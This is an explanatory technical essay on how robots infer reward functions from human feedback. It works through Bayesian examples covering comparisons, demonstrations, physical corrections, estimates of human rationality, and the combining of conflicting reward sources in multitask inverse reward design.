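Suppose the lawn is two tiles wide and crossing it saves two minutes, each worth 1. The weight per grass tile could be 0, −1 or −3, and given the designed reward, the robot assigns these values probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The numbers are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the designer tested the robot near some grass.

With weight w on each tile, the shortcut beats the path by 2 + 2w, which is +2, 0 or −4. The user rejects the shortcut. At β = 1, the update goes like this:

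| Grass weight | Prior | Chance of rejecting | Prior × chance | After one rejection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.095 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.049 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The products add up to 0.219, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. The last column repeats the calculation for a second, independent rejection of the same shortcut.

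After one rejection, the designer's weight of zero is still the most probable, but the robot's behaviour changes because the average weight has moved from −0.30 to −1.01. The penalty for crossing two tiles is now slightly larger than the benefit of saving two minutes, so the robot takes the path, by a margin equivalent to about a second and a half of travel. After the second rejection, the average is −1.88, and the robot will cross the two tiles only if that saves more than about 3.75 minutes.

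A demonstration works the same way, but with more options in the denominator. Suppose there is also a route that crosses one tile of lawn and takes a minute less than the path. If the user demonstrates the path, the posterior is 0.44, 0.30 and 0.26. The probability of the −3 weight rises slightly more than it did after the comparison, because the user also rejected the one-tile route.

At β = 5, the chance of rejecting the shortcut is about 0.00005 if the weight is 0, still 0.50 if it is −1, and almost 1 if it is −3. After one rejection, the posterior probabilities of these weights are 0.0003, 0.60 and 0.40, so a single answer nearly eliminates the designer's weight. After a second, they are roughly 0, 0.43 and 0.57. But the relative probability of −1 and −3 barely depends on β, because at −1 the two routes are equally good and the user picks either with probability 0.50 at any β.

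More strangely, contradictory answers can make the robot almost certain of a compromise. Suppose the user rejects the shortcut on Monday and accepts the same one on Tuesday. At β = 1, the posterior is 0.69, 0.31 and 0.01, which seems reasonable. At β = 5, the probability that the weight is −1 rises from a prior of 0.15 to 0.999, because any other weight would make one of the two answers a very unlikely mistake.

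Evidence cannot raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. A robot that takes the designed reward literally has a prior of 1 on weight 0 and 0 on every other weight. It would still drive across the lawn after ten straight rejections, even though at β = 1 it would give them a probability of about one in 1.7 billion.

A less obvious version of this happens when nobody thought to list the true weight. With priors of 0.85, 0.15 and 0, repeated rejections move the robot's belief toward −1 but never past it. The robot will then cross the two tiles to save anything over two minutes, even if the true weight is −3 and the user would want to save at least six.

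### Checking whether the answer was surprising

The total of 0.219 in the worked example is the probability that the robot assigned to a rejection before it happened. Statisticians call this a prior predictive probability and use it to check whether a prior fits the data. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, compute a P-value by adding up the prior predictive probabilities of every result no more probable than the observed one. A small P-value indicates a conflict.

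They illustrate this with an unknown success rate and a prior that puts most of its weight below one half. Ten trials at a true rate of 0.25 produced one success and a P-value of 0.74. Ten trials at a true rate of 0.9 produced nine successes and a P-value of 0.000117, which indicates a conflict with the prior. In that case, their formula for the most probable rate after the update gives 0.39, far below the true 0.9, and the posterior alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

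In the lawn example, the P-value is 0.22 after one rejection and 0.10 after two, so neither is below the conventional 0.05 threshold. The user has twice gone against the designer's value of zero, but the prior was uncertain enough that this isn't very surprising. The check has to use the original prior because, after the first update, the robot expects another rejection with probability 0.44, and a check against the updated beliefs would make the conflict look even less surprising.

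Even a tiny P-value wouldn't show who was wrong. Evans and Moshonov distinguish two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The prior may favour the wrong candidates, or the sampling model (the assumed process that produces the data) may be wrong, in which case the data are surprising under every candidate. They check the sampling model first, because checking the prior makes no sense if that model has failed. For the delivery robot, the prior comes from the designed reward, and the sampling model consists of the features, the options and β.

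A single rejection can't expose a bad sampling model here, because a weight of −3 makes it 98% probable. The designer may have been wrong about grass. But the user may also have slipped, or rejected the route because of a sprinkler that isn't among the robot's features. The posterior does divide the blame between some of these: at β = 1, there is a 43% chance that grass costs nothing and the user picked the worse route. At β = 5, that chance is 0.03%. The verdict on the designer therefore depends heavily on what the robot assumes about the user. (Some methods for physical corrections estimate β from the correction itself.)

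A different question can help test the sampling model. Suppose the user, who rejected the two-tile shortcut, accepts one that crosses four tiles to save the same two minutes. At β = 5, no candidate weight gives this pair of answers a probability above about one in 22,000, so the sampling model is probably wrong. Either β is too high or the lawns differ in some way the features don't capture. At β = 1, a weight of 0 gives the pair a probability of about 10%, so carelessness could easily explain the answers.

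More data will eventually overwhelm a bad prior that gives the truth some probability, but it won't fix a bad sampling model. Using several sources also means there are more possible conflicts to check for. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* points out that the prior, the assumed likelihood and the separate data sources can all conflict with one another. In *Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking*, Nott, Seah and colleagues (2021) embed the prior in a larger family of priors and find that different ways of expanding it can help identify the nature of a conflict.

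Evans and Moshonov think it's hard to justify adjusting a prior just to remove a conflict. They suggest collecting more data, or repeating the analysis with an uninformative prior to see whether the conflict matters in practice. With equal priors on the three grass weights, one rejection at β = 1 gives an average weight of −2.15, compared with −1.01 under the designer's prior. The robot takes the path under either prior when the shortcut saves two minutes. When it saves three, the robot crosses the lawn under the designer's prior but not under equal priors, so that would be a good time to ask the user.

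### Starting from demonstrations and choosing the questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses demonstrations to form the prior, then refines it with comparisons that the robot chooses. Its algorithm, DemPref, has no designed reward and instead uses the demonstrations as the rough first statement of what the person wants.

With linear weights ω, their formula for the starting belief is:

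b(ω) ∝ P(ω) · exp(β_D ω·ΣΦ(ξ_D))

The sum adds the features of all the demonstrations. As printed, the formula leaves out the denominator over alternative trajectories, which depends on ω and so shouldn't drop out. In the lawn example, the path crosses no grass, so the exponent is the same for every grass weight. Without the denominator, a demonstration of going around the lawn would therefore be no evidence about grass. Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02 in most experiments, which limits the influence of each demonstration and of any such error.

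To choose a question, the robot calculates how much information it expects from the answer:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

Subtracting the second term discourages the robot from asking questions the user would find hard. At β = 1, the original question about the two-tile lawn has an expected gain of 0.18 bits. A question about an eight-tile lawn that saves four minutes has an expected gain of 0.62 bits, because knowing which candidate weight is correct would let the robot predict the user's answer with at least 98% accuracy.

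Volume removal, an established method, selects questions only by how poorly the robot can predict their answers. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical trajectories is optimal by that standard, though it teaches the robot nothing. In their user studies, with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical Fetch robot arm, participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier.

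The robot stops asking questions when none is worth the effort of answering. This saves people's time, but it relies on the robot's estimate of how much it has left to learn. After the contradictory answers at β = 5, the robot has only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty left about the grass weight, so it would probably stop asking, even though the contradiction is a strong reason to continue.

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the value of demonstrations with simulated users. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref got as close to the true weights as comparisons alone did with 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a simulated Fetch task. Three demonstrations worked better than one in the landing task and, early on, in the driving task. In the Fetch task, three were worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to poorer demonstrations,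 which concentrated the prior further from the true weights. The missing denominator could also have contributed, since its effect grows with each demonstration.

They also proved that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because a robot that already has a demonstration can choose better questions. For a fixed set of answers, the order makes no difference because the terms of the posterior multiply. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, the advantage of starting with the demonstration was consistent but small. Jeon and colleagues likewise found that demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons later, when they let an algorithm choose the type of feedback in grid worlds.

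In one study, 15 people each trained a physical Fetch robot with five demonstrations alone and with DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the robot trained with DemPref significantly better at the task and preferred to use DemPref again. They didn't find it easier, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Many struggled to steer the arm. In several cases, the robot trained on demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that it never reached for the goal.

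None of these experiments deliberately set demonstrations against comparisons. The simulated demonstrations and answers came from the same true weights. In the Fetch study, people's clumsy demonstrations may well have conflicted with their answers, but Bıyık and colleagues didn't report how often that happened or how it affected the posterior.

### Four kinds of feedback in one neural network

The calculations above need either a short list of candidates or samples from the posterior, which becomes impractical for large problems. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, keep a separate likelihood for each kind of feedback but approximate the posterior with a neural network. For any state and action, the network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. Training maximises:

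Σ_m E[log p_m(feedback | R, Q)] − λ_KL · KL(q ‖ prior) + λ_TD · L_TD

The sum runs over the kinds of feedback. The first term favours rewards that make the feedback probable. The KL term penalises the learned distribution q for moving away from the prior. Q is a second network's estimate of the best total reward available after an action, and L_TD keeps that estimate consistent with the learned reward.

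The four likelihoods are:

- Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- In demonstrations, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), so the person tends to choose actions with good long-term results.
- Ratings depend on where the trajectory's reward, plus some noise, falls among a set of thresholds. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced.
- Stops become more likely as the robot's mistakes accumulate. The chance of a stop at a given step is 1 − exp(−λS), where S adds up how far each action so far fell short of the best one, with less weight on older mistakes.

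Baur and colleagues present this as a way to avoid setting the relative weight of each kind of feedback by hand. The training objective has no explicit weights to set, but β, λ and the other noise parameters still affect how much each source counts. The main experiments used simulated feedback, which made realistic values much easier to choose than they would be for real people.

The table shows how well policies trained on the learned rewards performed under the true reward, averaged over 10 runs. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward.

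| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
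| Lunar landing | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Averaging separately trained rewards did much worse than joint training on two of the grids, scoring 54.9 with the cliff and 47.3 with the trap. But the "all four" column also used more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every combination the same total of 64 samples on the grids, using all four kinds scored 52.9 with sparse rewards and 46.3 with the trap, while comparisons alone scored 70.0 and 74.5. Some pairs did very well, so combining kinds of feedback can help even when the total number of samples is fixed, but dividing those samples among all four often doesn't.

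The tests closest to a conflict corrupted one source of feedback at a time. In the comparison test, the simulated person answered almost at random (β = 0.01), but the model assumed the answers were reliable (β = 5). This lowered the score on the sparse grid from 80 to 20 when the model used comparisons alone, but only from 100 to 90 when it used all four kinds of feedback. Corrupting ratings or stops did equally little damage to the combined model on that grid and on the cliff grid.

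Corrupting demonstrations was much worse, reducing the combined score to 38 on the cliff grid and 50 on the sparse grid, about as low as when all four sources were corrupted together. A likely reason is that each grid had only one demonstration, and the model assumed β = 10 when the real value was 0.1. Random errors can partly cancel out across 64 comparisons, but a single demonstration has no others to offset its errors.

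Random answers are also easier to handle than contradictory ones. If a user preferred the lawn in all 64 comparisons but the demonstration avoided it, more comparisons would strengthen the conflict. Baur and colleagues didn't test such a case, and they leave the systematic biases and inconsistencies of real human feedback to future work.

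## Physical corrections that the robot's reward features cannot explain

A user who keeps going against the designed reward may be careless or want something that none of the robot's features measure. If β is fixed in advance, the robot can only attribute the disagreement to wrong weights or random error. The problem is clearest with physical corrections, where a person pushes a robot arm while it moves. The robot starts from designed weights and must very quickly infer from the push how to do the rest of the task.

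Under impedance control, the most common approach to physical interaction, the robot learns nothing from a person's push. The arm gives way like a spring and then returns to its planned trajectory, so the person has to keep pushing until the task ends. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treat the push as evidence about the true reward.

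### From a push to new weights

A push is a force at one moment, but the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The robot therefore bends its planned trajectory ξ_R in the direction of the push, moving neighbouring points along with the pushed one so that the path stays smooth. The result, ξ_H, is its guess at the trajectory the person wanted. The observation model is:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, w) ∝ exp(w·φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

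The first term gives higher probability to trajectories that score well under the true weights w. The second penalises effort, with weight λ, because the person is reluctant to push harder than necessary. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the normalising constant by expanding around the planned trajectory, which leaves w·[φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)] as the only part of the log-likelihood that depends on w. The approximation is most accurate near the current weights, because the planned trajectory is optimal for them.

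The designed weights w₀ enter through a Gaussian prior, a bell curve centred on w₀ with variance α. After one push, the most probable weights are those that maximise:

w·[φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)] − ‖w − w₀‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

w₁ = w₀ + α[φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)]

Each later push adds a step of the same form to the current weights, as if the prior had moved to those weights. The robot then plans a new trajectory and continues the task.

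Suppose the arm is carrying a mug, and two of its reward features are height above the table and closeness to a laptop, both scaled from 0 to 1. The designed weights are −0.2 for height and −0.5 for closeness. The planned trajectory has a height of 0.8 and a closeness of 0.3. A person pushes the arm down, so the intended trajectory has a height of 0.5 and the same closeness. With α = 1, the height weight becomes −0.2 + (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.5, and the laptop weight doesn't change. With α = 0.1, which reflects much more trust in the designer, the height weight only moves to −0.23.

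Learning under this rule stops because the person stops pushing once the arm does what they want. The rule itself does not make the steps smaller as the weights approach the true ones.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with impedance control in a study of 10 people. Participants corrected a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Learning significantly reduced the force they used, the time they spent pushing and the error in the arm's behaviour. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, participants rated the learning robot at 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot at 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable.

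The method keeps only the most probable weights from the posterior. In a small simulation, its normalised regret was only slightly higher (0.62) than that of a robot that tracked probabilities for two candidate weights (0.55). A more important limitation of the user study is that the robot always had a feature for the thing that needed correcting, so every push had a correct explanation among the available rewards.

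### A push about something the robot doesn't measure

Even when the robot has the right feature, a person's correction rarely changes only that feature. If the person's hand also slips sideways and raises closeness to the laptop from 0.3 to 0.4, the same update weakens the laptop penalty from −0.5 to −0.4, though nobody objected to the penalty.

Losey and colleagues address this by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In a simulation where the person tended to pull the arm toward their own body by accident, this cut the average number of corrections from 5.24 to 3.56. In a test with 12 people, the one-feature rule learned better final weights when two weights were wrong. When only the table weight was wrong, it protected the cup's orientation better but learned the table distance less accurately. It didn't significantly reduce pushing time or force in either case.

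The one-feature rule doesn't help when the relevant feature is missing, because the robot still updates the weight of whichever listed feature changed most. Suppose the mug starts to tip and the robot has no feature for tilt. The person twists the robot's wrist to straighten the mug, and the twist happens to raise the arm from 0.5 to 0.6. The robot attributes the correction to height and changes the height weight from −0.5, which was right, to −0.4.

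The new trajectory still tips the mug because no weight in the reward affects tilt, so the person twists again. If each twist raises the arm by the same amount, five twists erase the height penalty, and the mug still tips. Repeated corrections would normally help the robot learn, but here each one makes the learned reward worse.

### Estimating β from the effort of a push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate β from the person's input instead of setting it in advance. When no reward available to the robot explains the input well, the estimate is low and the robot learns less from that input, or nothing if β = 0.

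For demonstrations, they compute a joint posterior over weights and β. To separate β from the scale of the weights, they require all weight vectors to have length 1. They use 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and approximate the set of alternative trajectories with 1,500 samples.

That calculation is too slow for a robot in the middle of a task. For corrections, they assume that the person first chooses what feature values to produce and then chooses a push that produces them. All pushes with the same resulting features have the same reward, so the weights drop out and only effort matters. If u is the actual push and u\* is the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature values, the log-likelihood of β is, up to a constant:

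(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimator:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

So β̂ is high when the person wasted little effort. Take λ = 1 and a downward push with a squared force of 10. If the gentlest push with the same effect on the features has a squared force of 9.3, then β̂ = 7 / (2 × 0.7) = 5. The twist that straightened the mug may also have a squared force of 10, but a push with a squared force of 1.25 would have been enough to raise the arm as much, so β̂ = 0.4. The twist was a very inefficient way to raise the arm, which suggests that the person wasn't trying to raise it.

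To turn β̂ into a decision about how much to learn, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes in cases where they knew whether the robot had the relevant feature. They fitted a distribution of β̂ to each case and used Bayes' rule to calculate p, the probability that the listed features explain a new push. In terms of rewards, the update becomes:

w_new = w_old + α · p · [φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)]

The full expression for p also depends on how well the new weights explain the resulting features, so the robot has to solve for p and the weights together. Because people often change several features by accident, the robot estimates β separately for each feature.

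If p is 0.1 for the twist, the height weight moves from −0.5 to −0.49 instead of −0.4. After five twists it is −0.45 instead of 0. These smaller errors still accumulate because the robot cannot fix the tilt and the person has no reason to stop.

Bobu and colleagues tested the estimator on single pushes from 12 people, adding features to the robot's list or removing them afterwards. The estimates were close to zero when the list lacked the feature the person was correcting, and significantly higher when the list included it (p = 0.0017).

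Another 12 people corrected a robot that used either a fixed or an estimated β. The robot carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and its reward function included the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. Estimating β significantly reduced the gap between the features of the desired and actual trajectories when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when it was available. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a smaller update makes less change to weights that were already right, but it doesn't teach the robot the missing feature.

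### Clumsy pushes and missing features

A low β̂ can also come from someone who pushed sideways by mistake. A strong person may look unreliable too, because if they push twice as hard in the same direction and the features change in proportion, both squared forces quadruple and β̂ falls to a quarter of its value. In the example, β̂ for the efficient downward push would fall from 5 to 1.25.

What a low β̂ means also depends on how often people correct something the robot doesn't measure. Bobu and colleagues start from even odds. Suppose a certain β̂ is nine times as probable when the feature is missing as when it is listed. At even odds, there is a 90% chance that the feature is missing. But if only 5% of pushes concern missing features, the chance is 32%, and the person was more likely clumsy. The calibration data can't show how common such pushes are, because the researchers decided how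 many of each kind to collect.

More data can help. Bobu and colleagues' demonstration experiments, again with 12 people, gave the robot features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. They found:

| What people tried to do | Feature available? | Single demonstrations | All 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | High β on the right weights in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, lower β |
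| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | No clear favourite in the example shown | Right weights, fairly high β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β, no favourite in the example shown | Even lower β, no favourite |
| The same, from a different starting point | No | Some with high β on avoiding the laptop, others with low β | Low β, with a slight lean toward avoiding the laptop |

People did badly at the table task because the feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point. The best trajectory dropped straight to the table and skimmed along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Any one of these demonstrations looked like noise, though together they pointed to the right weights. When the feature was missing, more demonstrations didn't favour any particular set of weights. Whether the weights settle as data accumulate is therefore a better test for a missing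 feature than the value of β from a single input.

The last row shows how this test can fail. From the new starting point, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot drew the wrong conclusion with high confidence. More demonstrations from the same place could have strengthened the error if they had all followed such routes. Moving the laptop would help, because then no single weight on laptop distance would explain all the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues also call for diverse data, and warn that a richer set of rewards makes false explanations easier to find.

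A consistent habit is harder to rule out because its errors don't average out. If someone always twists the arm while pushing it down, repeated pushes look like evidence of a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose their input. Like a prior predictive check, it can detect a poor fit but not its cause.

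For a single push, it may not matter much whether the person was clumsy or the robot lacks a feature, since the robot should learn little in either case. But a clumsy person can correct the robot by trying again, while trying again won't help with a missing feature until a designer adds it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every candidate reward.

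### A rationality parameter for each feature

A person may also be careful about some features and neglect others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₙwₙφₙ(ξ))

Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probability. A weight of −5 with β = 0.1 therefore gives the same probability as a weight of −0.5 with β = 1. If someone's demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances, the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were concentrating on the mug.

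Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature fairly constant when they are paying attention to it. To find out how much variation is normal, the researchers simulate demonstrators attending to each possible subset of features. They also use a language model to remove features that probably don't matter for the task. The robot then names the features the person seems to have neglected and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

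When the robot learns from the combined data, it uses two preset values of β rather than estimating a separate one for each feature. In the new demonstrations, it assigns the high value to the named features and the low value to the others. It reverses these values for the original demonstrations. Merker and colleagues chose the two values using simulated feedback. The question resolves the ambiguity between β and w by giving the robot a reason to believe that β is high for the named feature.

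In simulation, a robot arm started with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, then received up to five more. The robot generally recovered the true reward better when it asked about the features that the method identified than when it asked about random ones. The method also worked with four irrelevant features added to the list. The simulated demonstrators completely ignored the neglected features and otherwise followed the assumed model.

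The user study, with 12 participants and a physical robot arm, compared three ways of asking for demonstrations. The robot either gave no guidance, showed the trajectory it currently considered best, or named the neglected feature. Normalised reward changed by an average of −0.018 with no guidance, −0.016 when the robot showed the trajectory, and +0.021 when it named the feature. The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant, but small on a scale from 0 to 1.

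The benefit also depended on how the robot weighted the data. Without the feature-specific β values, the demonstrations that followed a named feature gave a change of −0.017, about the same as the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied those values to all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. The benefit seems to come largely from knowing which feature each demonstration was about. In ordinary use, the robot would have this information only if it had asked. The researchers always supplied the correct feature name, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

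Naming a feature didn't significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five the robot's own trajectory and two no guidance. The request was also ambiguous. When asked to focus on distance to the laptop, some people kept as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before.

The method may mistake low variation in a feature for careful attention when the setting gave that feature no chance to vary. This can happen if every reasonable path passes the laptop at about the same distance. The robot also can only ask about features already on its list. It could ask for more care with the laptop, but if it has no feature for tilt, it can't ask about the tipping mug.

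## Two rewards that contradict each other: multitask inverse reward design

A robot that can't explain a person's correction can learn less from it and fall back on its designed reward. That makes sense only if the designed reward deserves more trust than the person's input. Krasheninnikov and colleagues study a case where two confident sources give the robot complete but contradictory reward functions, and it has no reason to trust one more than the other.

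In the paper's main example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always picks cake. A method that learns from language may infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices may infer with equal confidence that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may prefer toast but give in to cake. At least one method is confidently wrong, but we can't tell which from the two rewards alone.

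### Why multiplying the sources fails

Suppose Alice's favourite could be toast, cake or pasta, all equally likely at first. The language method gives toast a probability of about 99%, pasta 1% and cake 0.001%. The choice method gives the same figures with toast and cake swapped. Bayes' rule multiplies them, so toast and cake each score 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.00001, while pasta scores 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. After rescaling, the probability that Alice wants pasta is 83%, although each method alone put it at only 1%.

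The three scores add up to only 0.00012 before rescaling, so no candidate explains both conclusions well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect the posterior to be garbage in such cases, because rescaling turns tiny scores into high probabilities.

The same arithmetic is right when both sources are reliable. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds, where each of two experts has ruled out a different bed. The combined forecast should put almost all the probability on the third bed. Multiplicative pooling does this, whereas averaging the two forecasts gives that bed only 49.98%. Likewise, pasta would be a sound conclusion if both methods were right about what Alice doesn't want.

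A posterior computed from a wrong model can also look normal. *Model Misspecification in ABC* (Frazier, Robert and Rousseau, 2017) studies approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates data under candidate parameters and keeps the candidates whose data resemble the real data. With a wrong simulator, the posterior still concentrates on one value, but its credible intervals contain the true value less often than they should. Two versions of the method can also concentrate on completely different values.

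With continuous weights, the usual normal distributions make the problem worse. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, explains that when a normal prior and a normal likelihood conflict, the posterior concentrates between them and is consistent with neither. If one source estimates a weight as −1 and the other as −9, each with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior density at the midpoint, −5, is about 8.9 million times the density at either source's estimate.

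Gagnon proposes a curve with heavier tails, which penalises distant values less. If both sources in this example use a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, each source's value gets about 2.6 times the density of the midpoint, so the robot has two plausible answers instead of one false compromise. Gagnon also aims to discard the conflicting prior altogether, but he assumes that the data can be trusted, and the robot can't assume that about either of Alice's rewards.

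Better models of people would reduce these conflicts but are unlikely to remove them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the relationship between people's preferences and behaviour as very complex.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore look for a wider distribution over rewards instead of deciding who is right. The simplest one averages the two methods' probabilities, which gives toast and cake about 49.5% each. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that such averages are too uncertain when each source is well calibrated, but can suit overconfident sources. The average still leaves out rewards between the two, such as one for a person who cares about both health and taste.

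### Four properties of a good distribution

What the distribution should contain depends on how the robot will use it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two uses: asking questions about the reward, and acting without closing off options that might later matter. They propose four properties the distribution should have, which they call desiderata.

Call the two input weight vectors u and v, and let F(w) be the feature expectations of the behaviour that weights w produce. The properties are:

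- **Support for independent errors.** The distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other, so that wᵢ is either uᵢ or vᵢ for every feature i. If u is wrong about one feature and v about another, one of these mix-and-match rewards is correct.
- **Support for intermediate trade-offs.** For any two features i and j, the distribution should include rewards whose ratio wᵢ/wⱼ lies anywhere between uᵢ/uⱼ and vᵢ/vⱼ.
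- **Informativeness about behaviour.** In the strong version, if Fᵢ(u) = Fᵢ(v) for some feature, then Fᵢ(w) has that same value for every w in the distribution. The medium version applies only when u and v produce the same expectations for all features. The weak version applies only when every mix-and-match reward does.
- **Balance between behaviours.** Rewards drawn from the distribution should lead to each input's behaviour about equally often: P(F(w) = F(u)) ≈ P(F(w) = F(v)).

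Support matters most when the robot will use the reward in a new environment, because a wrong reward that worked in the old environment may fail there.

The robot needs informativeness to get anything done. If both inputs lead to washing dishes with soap, the robot should use soap without asking. But both inputs could be wrong about soap, and a distribution that allows for this also makes the robot less sure about everything the inputs got right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that no method can be both fully robust and fully informative.

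### Fitting one reward to a mixture of behaviours

Their method, multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), borrows the central assumption of inverse reward design: a reward is evidence mainly through the behaviour it produces in the training environment. MIRD supposes that each input reward produces nearly optimal behaviour for some task, and treats the true reward as one that calls for a mixture of the two behaviours. To draw one reward from the distribution, it takes three steps:

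1. Draw a mixing share b between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, each of which comes from a robot optimising u with probability b and from one optimising v otherwise.
3. Fit a single weight vector w to the whole set by inverse reinforcement learning, as though one person had demonstrated all of it.

Repeating the procedure gives a sample of rewards. In the experiments, both parameters of the Beta distribution are 0.5, which makes shares near 0 or 1 more common than shares near one half.

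The fitting step uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator makes noisy choices, with k as the rationality parameter. The algorithm adjusts the weights until a robot following them produces the same average features as the trajectories.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that matching features is a reasonable goal because, under a linear reward, it also matches the true return. Many weight vectors can produce the same match, and the maximum-entropy principle is used to choose between them. The match therefore guarantees much more about behaviour in that environment than about the weights.

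### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 says that every reward w in the MIRD distribution produces behaviour that is a weighted average of the behaviours of the inputs:

F(w) = αF(u) + (1 − α)F(v), for some α between 0 and 1

This holds when the robot chooses actions with the same k as in the fitting step, and a large enough k brings the robot's choices as close as desired to exact optimisation. MIRD therefore has the strong version of informativeness. For example, if both inputs use two spoonfuls of soap, every average of the two also uses two. MIRD also has balance when the Beta parameters are equal.

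Theorem 2 is a bound on the true return. For any true weights w\*:

min over w in the distribution of w\*·F(w) = min(w\*·F(u), w\*·F(v))

The proof takes one line, because the return is linear in the features and an average of two numbers can't be lower than the smaller one. So following any single reward from the distribution is never worse than following the worse of the two inputs. Adding the rewards together doesn't give this guarantee. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an example in which maximising u leads to one end state and maximising v leads to another, and a third feature equals 1 in both. Maximising u + v leads to a different end state, where that feature is 0. If the third feature is what the person cares about, the sum does worse than either source.

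The bound still allows terrible behaviour if both input rewards produce it. By the same reasoning, a MIRD reward never does better than the better input, since an average can't exceed the larger of two numbers. The theorem covers only the environment in which the robot simulated the trajectories, and only a robot that follows one sampled reward. A robot that maximises expected reward over the whole distribution follows the mean of the samples, which can produce behaviour that none of them would.

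### The variant and the simpler methods

MIRD lacks both kinds of support, because its behaviour always lies between that of u and that of v. A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", differs only in that it simulates trajectories from all the mix-and-match rewards instead of just u and v. The proportion of trajectories from each reward comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta distribution to more than two shares. The number of mix-and-match rewards doubles with each feature on which u and v differ, so 20 such features would produce about a million.

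Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare both versions with five methods that work directly on the weights:

- The additive method uses the single reward u + αv, with α set by hand.
- The Gaussian method treats each input as the true reward plus normal noise and multiplies the likelihoods. With a flat prior and noise of standard deviation 1, the posterior is a bell curve around (u + v)/2 with variance ½ for each weight.
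- Convex combinations draw a random share b and use bu + (1 − b)v.
- Mix-and-match combinations do the same with random shares of all the mix-and-match rewards.
- Uniform points picks one mix-and-match reward at random.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from economics, supports the additive method when each utility function is correct, but here at least one isn't. The theorem suggests that maximising a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities leads to outcomes that can't be improved for one person without harming another.

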